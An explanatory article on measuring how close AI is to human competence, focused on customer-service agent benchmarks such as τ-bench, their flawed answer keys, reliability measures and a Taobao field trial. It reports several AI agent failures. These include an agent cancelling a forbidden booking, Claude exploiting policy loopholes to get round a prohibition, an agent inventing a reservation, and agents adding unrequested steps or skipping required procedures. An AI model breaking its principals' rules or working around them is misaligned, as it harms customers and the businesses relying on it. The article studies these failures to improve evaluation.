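# Customer service, summarisation, robot agility and driving as tests of how close AI is to human-level competence

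## What it means to judge AI by everyday human tasks

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of human tasks at least as well as people. Definitions differ on which people and which tasks count, and the near-synonym artificial general intelligence (AGI) also has several competing definitions. Nobody can test a machine on everything a person does, so researchers and onlookers pick examples such as answering a customer, summarising a book, moving nimbly or driving in an unfamiliar city. People take failure at one of these tasks as a sign that human-level AI is far off, and success as a sign either that it is near or that the task was easier than it looked.

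Judging AI by an everyday task assumes that the task is diagnostic, meaning that success or failure at it is good evidence about general ability. Chess once looked diagnostic. Then IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Adams, Arel and colleagues observed in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) that it could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

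Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why skill at chess is evidence of general intelligence in a person but not in a program. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through a general capacity that could also have been used to learn something else. Engineers can give a program the skill directly, through built-in knowledge or far more training data than a person ever sees, and the program's play is then evidence of the engineers' intelligence. Chollet concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks. Anyone who claims that a driverless taxi shows general intelligence has to answer that argument, probably by showing that driving is too varied for engineers to have prepared the system for it in detail.

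### From the imitation game to a cup of coffee

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, to see whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. The game therefore compares the machine with a measured human result, which is how often the man deceives the interrogator. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

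In Turing's imitation game, the answers are typewritten. Players may boast of strength or heroism, but the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations. Turing wanted this sharp line between intellectual and physical capacities, which excludes agility and driving from the test. He also conceded that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and lose the game for that reason, just as a man posing as a machine would give himself away by slow arithmetic. Failure would therefore prove little, and Turing based his argument on what success would show. Chollet objects that the game leaves the decision to judges who have no clear definition of what they are looking for.

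Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chose tasks closer to ordinary life. Reddy (1988) set problems for the decades ahead in *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, his address as president of the field's main American society. Mani (2021) revisited them thirty years later in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*. The problems included a chess champion, a telephone that translates, a car that avoids accidents, and machines that learn as people do. Such a machine might read a first-year physics textbook and answer questions on its chapters, or assemble an appliance after watching a mechanic do it. In *Grand Challenges of AI*, Reddy (2019) still listed summarising books, talks, music and films as unsolved, along with an encyclopedia on demand and remote repair in space.

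The textbook problem shows how a challenge can become easier when it is turned into a test. Reddy considered the challenge met in 2019, when a system from the Allen Institute for AI answered over 90 per cent of the questions in a New York science exam for eighth-graders, aged about 13. Mani pointed out that the result covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. The level had also dropped from first-year physics to eighth-grade science. By Reddy's own figures, methods that did little more than search text for sentences linking the question to one of the answers already scored 58.1 per cent. For example, one question was what may cause infections, and the text contained a sentence about products contaminated with microorganisms.

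Reddy and Mani also disagree about self-driving cars. Reddy considered the matter settled in 2005, when five driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by the US military's research agency. Mani returned to the original aim of cutting the rate of road deaths by 80 to 90 per cent, and judged it a little more than half achieved. US deaths per mile travelled had fallen by 51 per cent between 1988 and 2018, partly because of airbags and seat belts.

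Adams and colleagues, a dozen researchers whose article grew out of a 2009 workshop, tried to prevent this sort of slippage. They took their goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who defined human-level AI as machines being able to do most of the work people do for pay. They insisted that a task was not well defined until someone had specified the environment in which the machine would do it. In driving, for example, much of the engineering from the desert race would have been useful for the city race that followed, but the teams still had to rethink the task. They therefore proposed scenarios, each a set of tasks in a stated environment. A machine might learn unfamiliar video games using only the screen and the controller, attend a preschool, work through a primary school reading curriculum, retell a story as a film, or take part in a high school class through a virtual character.

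The scenario that became popular came from a remark by Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee. In Adams and colleagues' version, the robot starts at the front door of a household that has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers. It knocks, explains itself, enters when invited, finds the kitchen and the coffee, makes a cup to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but not receive physical help. Most ten-year-olds could do this reliably after a little practice.

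The authors worried that a system could pass a long list of tasks without any general ability if it were what programmers call a big switch statement, a bundle of narrow programs, one for each task, with a simple selector on top. They thought the coffee test would be very hard to cheat because kitchens vary too much to program each one in advance, so the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. This answer to the problem of chess depends on a guess about engineering costs.

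### Why these four tasks

Customer service, summarising, agile movement and driving keep coming up in arguments about AI, partly because most adults can do them or could learn to, so a machine's failure is easy to notice. They also combine abilities that laboratory tests tend to separate. A customer service worker has to understand a muddled complaint, apply the company's rules to it and then update a booking. Summarising takes judgement about what to leave out. A driver has to see, steer and predict what the cyclist ahead will do, all at nearly the same time. Agility requires physical skill, and machines have often struggled with physical tasks that toddlers can manage, a pattern usually called Moravec's paradox.

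Most of the systems that take on the office work among these tasks are large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a booking system, over many steps.

### Turning a claim into a test

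As stated, the claim that AI cannot summarise a novel as well as a person can is too vague to be proved wrong.

How well a model summarises a novel depends partly on which novel is chosen. A model asked to summarise *Middlemarch* will have been trained on study guides and reviews of it, so it may produce a good summary without reading the book. It won't have that help with a novel published last week. The length of the summary also matters, because writing a paragraph and writing ten pages require different skills.

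How well a model's summary of a novel scores depends partly on who judges it. Readers who know the book can spot invented events, such as a wedding that never took place, but they are slow and expensive, and other readers can judge little except the prose. Another language model could judge cheaply, but someone has to check that its verdicts agree with those of careful people. The result also depends on the human competitor, who might be an editor with a week to spare, a student with one evening, or a person who read the novel last summer and is working from memory.

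The organisers must also decide how to score the summaries. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and informative if it includes what matters most. Two true sentences about the heroine's childhood would be faithful but nearly useless. The organisers might have judges compare summaries in pairs and declare a draw if the judges prefer the machine's half the time. Or they might fail any summary that contains an invented event, however well it reads. The claim could turn out false when the test uses a famous novel, hurried judges and the student for comparison, but still be true when it uses a new novel, expert judges and the editor.

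Chollet describes a benchmark as a set of inputs for which the desired outcome is known, so that anyone can run a system on them and score the response. Unlike human review, benchmarks are easy to repeat and the same for every system. Chollet also notes that developers who work towards one number tend to neglect whatever it doesn't measure, and that winning entries in prediction contests often prove too specialised for the real version of the problem. Summarisation is hard to benchmark this way because a novel has no single correct summary to score against.

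### Which humans, and how good are they?

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task, and under the same conditions, as the AI. Many tests lack a proper one. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards up to 15 points for a human baseline. A benchmark that gives a human score without explaining where it came from gets 10. For full marks, the explanation should include whether the people were average or expert.

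"Human level" is rarely 100 per cent, even on easy work. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a test of tasks that people should find simple. Four people independently tried each of 315 initial questions, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and individual attempts were correct 80.3 per cent of the time. The researchers removed the questions that fewer than three of the four had solved, and later trimmed the set to 136. On those, individual attempts were correct 90.8 per cent of the time, so the choice of questions raised the human baseline by about ten points.

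*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning experiments, uses a very different baseline, the best of at least two specialists' attempts at each task. The 24 specialists had directly relevant research experience, and each was paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. A system could fall short of this baseline and still do better than most specialists usually do.

The human score on a test depends partly on how individual answers are combined. If three people each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their average score is 80 per cent, but a majority vote among them is right 89.6 per cent of the time. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that claims of superhuman scores in natural language understanding (NLU) lacked adequate grounds. It recommended that researchers report how many people answered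 each item, what training and guidelines they had, and whether the final figure was an average or a vote. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, also calls for the statistical uncertainty of the human score and any difference between the tests the people and the AI took. These details matter because bored or badly paid volunteers may do poorly, which makes the AI look good by comparison.

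### Once, every time, and somewhere new

When people say that AI "can" or "cannot" do a task, they may be talking about whether a system has ever done it, whether it does it reliably, or whether it does it in conditions nobody prepared it for. A single good demonstration establishes only the first of these.

Measuring an AI agent's dependability requires repeated trials of the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses an approach borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering to separate reliability from average success. Suppose two agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time on a hundred tasks. The first always completes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, while the second has an 80 per cent chance of completing any task on each attempt. The paper measures consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the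 success rate on that task, and averaging the results. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. An employer could give the first agent its 80 tasks and keep the other 20 for people, but would need to check everything the second agent did. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the consistency score is meaningful only alongside the success rate. A related measure, pass^k, is the chance of completing the same task in all of k attempts.

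Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. They leave the damage out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. This matters more for driving, where a poor left turn can kill someone, than for summarisation, where a mistake wastes an afternoon.

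Their tests of robustness cover small disturbances that a developer can anticipate, such as a tool that times out or a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Chollet calls coping with these local generalization. He reserves "broad generalization" for handling situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen, across a category of related tasks. His examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that passes Wozniak's coffee test.

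People prepare too. Adams and colleagues allow a ten-year-old about a week of instruction and practice in making coffee, in a variety of homes and with a variety of methods, after which the child should manage in the vast majority of houses. A fair comparison has to account for how much preparation the machine had and how different the new kitchen is from the ones it has already seen.

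## Customer service in simulation

Much of customer service ends in a recorded result, such as a refund, a changed seat or a cancelled order. A program can compare that result with the correct one without judging the conversation, which makes customer service easier to benchmark than summarising a novel. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), whose tau stands for "tool-agent-user", applies this method to an online shop and an airline.

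τ-bench comes from Sierra, which sells customer service agents to businesses and has extended the test several times. Sierra therefore has a commercial interest in what buyers think a good agent must do. It publishes the tasks and code, which researchers elsewhere have used to find many mistakes in the test.

### Inside a τ-bench task

In each task, an AI agent has a written conversation with a customer and uses software tools to look things up and make changes. The airline's fictional database holds 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the database. It also has a written policy on baggage, refunds, changes and cancellations, with rules that vary by membership tier and cabin class. The tools enforce only some of these rules. They reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, for example,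 but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, so the agent must work out the allowance from the policy.

A second language model, the simulated customer, receives private instructions and improvises the wording. In one of the shop's tasks it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. The instructions add that Davis is in debt, sad and "very brief".

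After the conversation, a program checks that the database is identical to the one the answer key produces, which in this task means a single return of the water bottle. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. If either check fails, the agent gets zero for the task.

This kind of grading requires every task to have exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations, tightened any instructions that left the customer a choice, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for tasks the agent rarely solved. They acknowledged that an agent could break the policy and still pass. For example, it could process a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation and leave the correct record.

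### When the customer asks for something forbidden

OpenRouter, a company that connects developers to many AI models, gives a worked example in its *τ²-Bench* leaderboard. A customer wants to remove a passenger called Sophia from a booking for two, but the policy doesn't allow agents to change the number of passengers. To pass, the agent must find the reservation, follow this rule, and move both passengers to basic economy instead. It must also tell the customer the correct refund, $5,244. The checker looks for that one cabin change in the database and for the string "5244" in the agent's messages.

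Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, first tried to change a booking using a made-up reservation number and a passenger name, John Doe, that appears nowhere in the data. After finding the real booking, it submitted a list of one passenger for a reservation that had two. The tool rejected the call, and the model repeated it four times. It then quoted the customer a $200 refund.

In some tasks, the agent only has to refuse. In another of OpenRouter's examples, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours earlier without insurance, and the policy forbids this cancellation. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, looked up the booking, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund, though in another run it refused and passed. An agent that refused every request, or transferred every customer to a human, would also have passed, because the checker only tests whether the database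 is unchanged. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic checkers, found that on 24 of the 50 airline tasks the checker cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing, so an idle agent could pass almost half the tasks.

A capable agent can fail for the opposite reason. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of how that model handled customers who wanted to change basic economy flights, which the policy prohibits. Claude found that it could cancel the booking and make a new one, or upgrade the cabin and then change the flight, since the prohibition covers only basic economy. The answer key listed a refusal as the correct response, so these solutions lowered Claude's score. Yet Yao and colleagues had illustrated their paper with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy flight and offers to cancel and rebook.

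Whether a supervisor would praise or reprimand an employee for using these loopholes depends on why the airline has the rule. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes, so the score had depended partly on how clear the policy was.

### Passing once and passing every time

A company's agent handles the same request repeatedly, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate on a single attempt.

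Suppose researchers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. Their estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom counts all possible groups of k runs, and the top counts the groups in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, there are five possible groups of four runs and only one contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.2. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fourth power would give 0.41, and that shortcut overstates reliability on average.

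Pass^4 distinguishes between the two agents described in the previous section, which each succeed 80 per cent of the time. The one that always solves the same tasks scores 80 per cent. The one with an 80 per cent chance on every attempt scores 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, if its attempts are independent. Programmers often use a less strict measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. The inconsistent agent's pass@4 would be 99.8 per cent. Pass@k suits code because a developer can test four versions and keep one that runs, but a customer seeking a refund usually gets only one attempt.

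In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61 per cent in the shop and 35 per cent at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was about 25 per cent. If every attempt at a shop task had independently had a 61 per cent chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent. So GPT-4o could do some shop tasks dependably and many others only sometimes.

### Customers with phones, banks with manuals

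The first extension, τ²-bench, added a telecoms company with 114 tasks. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), only the agent could use tools in the original test, but in the telecoms tasks the customer can use them too. The agent may have to talk a customer through changing a setting on their own phone and then find out whether it worked. Sierra built these tasks with a program that combines small steps, such as "toggle mobile data", whose effects another program can verify.

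*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) removes the short policy and the complete list of tools. Its fictional bank has 698 documents, totalling about 195,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each of the 97 tasks requires between one and 33 tool calls, and the average task draws on 18.6 documents. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after finding the documents that mention them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the card's rules and transaction history require the agent to cancel it.

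When the test came out in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best pass^1, at 25.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues then gave each model exactly the documents it needed, but the best result, from Claude Opus 4.5, was still only 39.7 per cent. Finding the right documents was therefore only part of the difficulty, and the models also made mistakes when combining several rules and applying them to a customer's account.

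According to Sierra's later update, *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 raised the best pass^1 to 37.4 per cent, and pass^4 rose from 9.3 to 20.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 made about nine searches per task, against 19 for GPT-5.2, but its searches were more precise, and it searched again when the customer brought up something new. Many models still failed by adding steps nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the best score today is probably higher.

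The τ-voice extension runs 278 of the shop, airline and telecoms tasks as phone calls. A program turns the simulated customer's words into speech, adds street noise and telephone compression, cuts out fragments of the audio and controls when the caller interrupts. The tools, policies and grading stay the same, so researchers can compare the results directly with those from the text version.

Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score for a voice agent rose from 30 per cent in August 2025, with an OpenAI model, to 67 per cent in April 2026, with an xAI model. The best text agents scored about 85 per cent. The xAI model accounted for 29 points of the increase, which Sierra attributes to its ability to reason before it speaks. In earlier trials, voice agents most often failed at the start of the call, when they misheard a name or an email address and could not verify the caller's identity.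 The callers' accents are synthetic, all calls are in English, and the test does not score how natural the agent sounds, so real calls could be harder or easier.

### Mistakes in the answer key

An agent that follows the policy will fail some τ-bench tasks, because their answer keys violate it. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), working at Amazon, checked the shop and airline tasks and published a corrected version. In one shop task, the answer key required exchanging an item for an identical one, although the policy requires exchanges to be for a different option. In one airline task, the key required giving a $150 certificate for a delayed flight to a customer who didn't want to change or cancel the booking, although the policy allows certificates only after a change or cancellation.

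Because of this audit, Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group whose reliability measures appeared in the previous section, discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Their results page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists the faults. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details or include cancellations that the policy forbids. Some instructions are ambiguous, and some involve dates that have already passed.

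The faults lower scores a great deal. An agent that solved all 26 sound tasks and none of the others would score 52 per cent on the full set. The best accuracy is 58.8 per cent on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which covers all 50 tasks, and 83.1 per cent on the 26 sound tasks.

They also help to explain why newer models don't beat older ones on *TAU-bench Airline*, an older Princeton leaderboard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, both from the first half of 2025, share first place at 56 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which came out that August, have best scores of 54 and 48 per cent. With nearly half the tasks faulty, a better model has little room to score higher, and on some tasks it loses marks for following the policy. Chance also affects the ranking, because each entry comes from one run of 50 tasks. The eight points between first place and GPT-5 amount to four tasks, and the standard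 error of a score near 50 per cent is about seven points. Princeton also removed one set of results after discovering that the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

Sierra has since repaired many tasks, and its 2026 release, *τ³-Bench*, which brought banking and telephone calls into the main test, includes corrections from Amazon and Anthropic. But Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), who translated the test into Japanese for *J-tau*, judged that about 10 per cent of the airline and shop tasks were still invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent has to guess which one is in the answer key. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1 per cent on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair and 27.8 per cent on six faulty ones. Its score on those six rose to 77.8 per cent in the repaired Japanese version.

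Yano and colleagues also found an error in the opposite direction. The software treated an agent's empty replies as technical faults, tried again, and left the run out of the average if the problem persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended half of its airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3 per cent. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7 per cent. Strong models' scores changed much less.

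### Scores in late 2026, and the missing human

Yano and colleagues' October 2026 results cover some of the strongest recent models. The English scores below use their corrected counting but still include the faulty tasks, while the Japanese scores use repaired tasks.

| Model | Language | Airline | Shop | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Japanese | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Japanese | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
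| GPT-5.6 Sol | English | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | English | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | English | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

On this test, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, which anyone can download, match or beat GPT-5.6 Sol. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford collection of test results, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to separate them. OpenRouter disagrees about the airline tasks, because the top models on its leaderboard still fail about one in five. GPT-5.1 led that table in November 2026 with 80.0 per cent. But OpenRouter runs the test to compare the companies that host models, and it warns that changing the simulated customer shifts all the scores.

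The dispute depends on what caused the remaining failures. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify GLM-5.2's 63 failed conversations from the Japanese shop. It attributed 23 to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and four to the grading. The simulated customer follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese than in English, so its share of the failures may be lower in the original English version. Even so, the best agents' real error rate on short, well-specified requests is probably well below the 10 to 20 per cent that their scores suggest.

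The tests appear to have no human baseline, so these results don't show whether the agents are better or worse than people. Two reviewers checked every banking task and worked through at least one valid solution by hand. This shows that a careful person with the right documents can do the work, but not how often a trained employee would succeed with a customer waiting.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how far simulated customers depart from human behaviour by having people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concluded that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people when testing agents. A high score in simulation is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent would handle real callers than the same score with human customers would be. There is also no score for humans in the agent's role to compare it with.

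### Has reliability kept up?

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were the 26 sound airline ones and 165 from GAIA, a test of research questions that involve web browsing and files. They set the models to behave as predictably as possible where the settings allowed. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, rearranged the data format and made tools fail at random.

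Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, and less than accuracy did. The gain was moderate on the airline tasks and barely noticeable on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools but often did worse when someone reworded the request. The newest models were better at estimating how likely they were to have succeeded, but little better at giving the same result every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

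In Princeton's figures for the sound airline tasks, the least accurate agent scored 32.1 per cent for accuracy and 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most accurate scored 83.1 per cent and 0.88. Comparing these scores somewhat exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because even the weakest agents already score highly on several parts of the reliability measure, such as coping with faulty tools. Relative to a perfect score, the best agent closes about three-quarters of the weakest one's shortfall in accuracy and about three-fifths of its shortfall in reliability. The score for getting the same result each time rises only from 0.69 to 0.77, partly because the weakest agent fails many tasks consistently.

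Another language model checked the airline conversations for broken rules: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and customers persuading the agent to ignore the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the old ones, and the best agent on Princeton's list broke them in about 2 per cent of runs. Serious violations were rare. At a company with a million customers, 2 per cent would still be 20,000 conversations, with no person reviewing them before the money moved.

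The errors that decide whether a task succeeds are mostly in the few steps that change the database. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of these steps in each run with the number in a correct run. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 96 per cent, against 19 per cent for each extra or missing lookup. Part of this difference comes from the grading, which mainly checks the database, where an unnecessary lookup leaves no trace. The finding is still useful because database changes made up only about a sixth of the steps counted. Claude's success rate rose by 9 per cent in relative terms on the airline tasks and 7 per cent on the shop tasks when it had to ask the customer to confirm each database change and also received reminders of the rules and a tidier record of the conversation.

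### The right result by the wrong route

In regulated work, an agent can leave a correct database record and still have treated the customer unlawfully. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank about an unauthorised payment. Some banks require written confirmation of such a report, and Regulation E, an American rule, obliges them to tell the customer so at the time and to give the address for sending it. Two agents may file identical disputes although only one gave that notice, and a check of the final database would pass both.

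The benchmark has 120 tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and it grades the result and the procedure separately. Seven models attempted every task, for a total of 840 runs. They reached the right result in 69.3 per cent of runs, but reached it while following the required procedure in only 13.8 per cent. In banking, the figures were 94.3 and 5.7 per cent. The best model, GLM-5.1, did both in 21.7 per cent of its runs.

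Overly harsh judging doesn't seem to explain so large a gap, although a language model decides whether the agent met many of the requirements. An expert reviewed 120 of the conversations and agreed with the judge on 88 per cent. The published error rates imply that the judge passed 33 of the 120 and the expert passed 27, so the judge was, if anything, a little lenient. But the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the judge, and the experts were software engineers, not specialists in banking law. The standard is also strict, since one missing item fails the whole run. The seven models don't include the strongest of late 2026, which might do considerably better.

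In the more recent *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Banerjee, Lan and Cao tested 16 systems on 555 tasks. They work for Salesforce, which sells customer management software and AI agents that work with it. They checked the agent's actions, the order of those actions, its reply, the final records and whether it left alone what it was supposed to. In one run, the agent replied correctly and took the expected steps in the right order, but it processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Only the check on the final records caught the mistake, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

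Overall success ranged from 64.3 to 83.6 per cent. Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas, with an average of 56.4 per cent and a best score of 68.0 per cent. The leading system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5 per cent over three rounds and completed 78.2 per cent of tasks in all three. If its failures had been random, it would have completed only about 63 per cent of tasks in all three rounds, so most of its failures were on tasks it repeatedly failed.

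On the 165 tasks that included a prohibition, the systems avoided doing anything forbidden in 91.2 per cent of attempts but met every requirement in only 66.8 per cent. Most failed attempts therefore involved no forbidden action. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that today's agents are better at avoiding forbidden actions than at completing every required step.

Companies can reduce the problem by giving the model less to remember. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes JourneyBench, a test from Observe.AI, which supplies software to call centres. Each procedure is a flowchart, such as the steps from an identity check to a loan decision, and a conversation scores zero if the agent skips a step, adds one or takes two in the wrong order. The researchers ran 703 simulated conversations in two ways. In one, the agent received the whole procedure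 at the start. In the other, a separate program tracked the flowchart and showed the agent only the current step and its tools.

GPT-4o scored 0.564 out of 1 when given the whole procedure at once and 0.717 when given one step at a time. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 with one step at a time, better than GPT-4o with the whole procedure. The stepwise approach helped most when a tool failed, raising GPT-4o's score from 0.511 to 0.857, because an agent with the full procedure tended to continue despite the failure. These are old models, and newer ones may need less help.

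A program that controls the order of the steps can't ensure that the agent says the right things. In Yu and colleagues' test, the software already submitted a form only after the customer had confirmed its contents. Of the 466 runs that reached the right result by a faulty procedure, 329 broke none of the rules that a program could check. They failed only on points that the language model judged, such as whether the agent had given a required explanation or made a misleading promise.

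## Customer service in real companies

Companies that use AI agents to serve real customers also have human staff who do the same job, which the simulated tests lack, but they seldom publish a fair comparison of the two. They usually publish the share of contacts that the AI "handled", which can include customers who hung up as well as those who got a refund.

### Four success rates from one week of contacts

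The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the system solves the customer's problem without a human agent. The deflection rate is the share that never reach a human agent, whether or not anyone solved the problem. Call centres also use "containment" to mean deflection.

Suppose 100 people contact an online shop in one week, all starting with its bot. The bot solves 45 of their problems. Twenty people give up, and eight of those try again within three days. Ten leave happy, but two weeks later their answers turn out to be wrong. The remaining 25 reach a human agent. The shop built the bot for simple requests, such as tracking a parcel. These account for 40 of the 100 contacts, and the bot solves 36 of them. The shop can now choose among several accurate figures to report.

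| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The bot solved the problem | All 100 contacts | 45% |
| No human agent, and no repeat contact within three days | All 100 contacts | 67% |
| No human agent | All 100 contacts | 75% |
| The bot solved the problem | The 40 simple requests | 90% |

The shop would struggle to work out the first figure, because customers stop typing both when they are satisfied and when they give up. The second figure is a common compromise, but here it counts 22 unsolved problems as solved.

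High deflection doesn't require advanced AI. Astvansh (2025) obtained the chat records of an American retailer that used a basic chatbot. The bot handled 341,879 chats alone and passed 96,833 to a human agent, a deflection rate of 78 per cent. These counts don't show how many of the customers served only by the bot got the help they wanted.

The same caution applies to the trade press. An article in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), an industry magazine, reports a containment rate above 97 per cent for AI voice agents, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for older automated systems, and cites internal findings. It also says that AI agents have recently begun to do better than people. Containment rates can't establish this, though it may be true, because a caller who gives up can count as contained.

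### A trial on Taobao

Nobody appears to have published a good trial in which a current AI support agent works alone on a random share of a company's contacts while trained staff handle the rest. The closest is an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, but it tested AI under human supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the experiment.

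Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. For 17 days, an AI agent led some of the chats assigned to the 302 workers in one group. It led only chats that the company considered standard enough for it, and a worker supervised each one and could take over. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves, including the standard ones. Wang and colleagues compared how much each group's results had changed from the previous two weeks, when nobody had the AI.

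On the standard chats, the AI group's conversations became 16.8 per cent shorter, and customers' ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days did not change significantly, so their problems were apparently solved about as often. Repeat contact is only a rough sign of an unsolved problem, though, because some dissatisfied customers never come back.

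Ratings of the workers' remaining chats rose slightly, by 0.091 points, probably because the workers could give those chats more attention. Across all chats, service was 3.2 per cent faster, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly.

These results cover a small part of the job. Standard chats were 5.8 per cent of the total, and of those the AI started, it finished 35 per cent without a person taking over. It therefore completed about 2 per cent of its group's chats alone. Alibaba kept the other 94 per cent of chats away from the AI, so the trial can't show how it would have done on them.

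Wang and colleagues also compared each AI chat that a person took over with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. When the problem was beyond the AI's abilities, the chat took 19.1 per cent longer than its match, but ratings and repeat contacts were about the same. When monitoring software had called in the worker because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.928 points lower and repeat contacts six percentage points higher. The workers also put less effort into these chats, sending fewer messages and proposing fewer solutions.

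That last comparison is probably too harsh on the AI. The software picked out chats that were already going badly, and some of those customers would have lost their tempers with a person too. Matching on the type of issue and the customer's history can't fully correct for this. The pay scheme may also have mattered. For ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a quality bonus, but for the standard chats it seems to have paid by volume alone, which gave workers little reason to calm an angry customer.

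The chats that the AI completed alone are biased in the opposite direction, because they had gone smoothly enough that nobody stepped in. They were 64.6 per cent shorter than the chats they were matched with, with no measurable difference in repeat contacts, but their ratings were 0.858 points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI's way of communicating lowered the ratings. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended, so it either valued the speed more than the ratings or had already decided to adopt the system.

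### Selling and collecting debts

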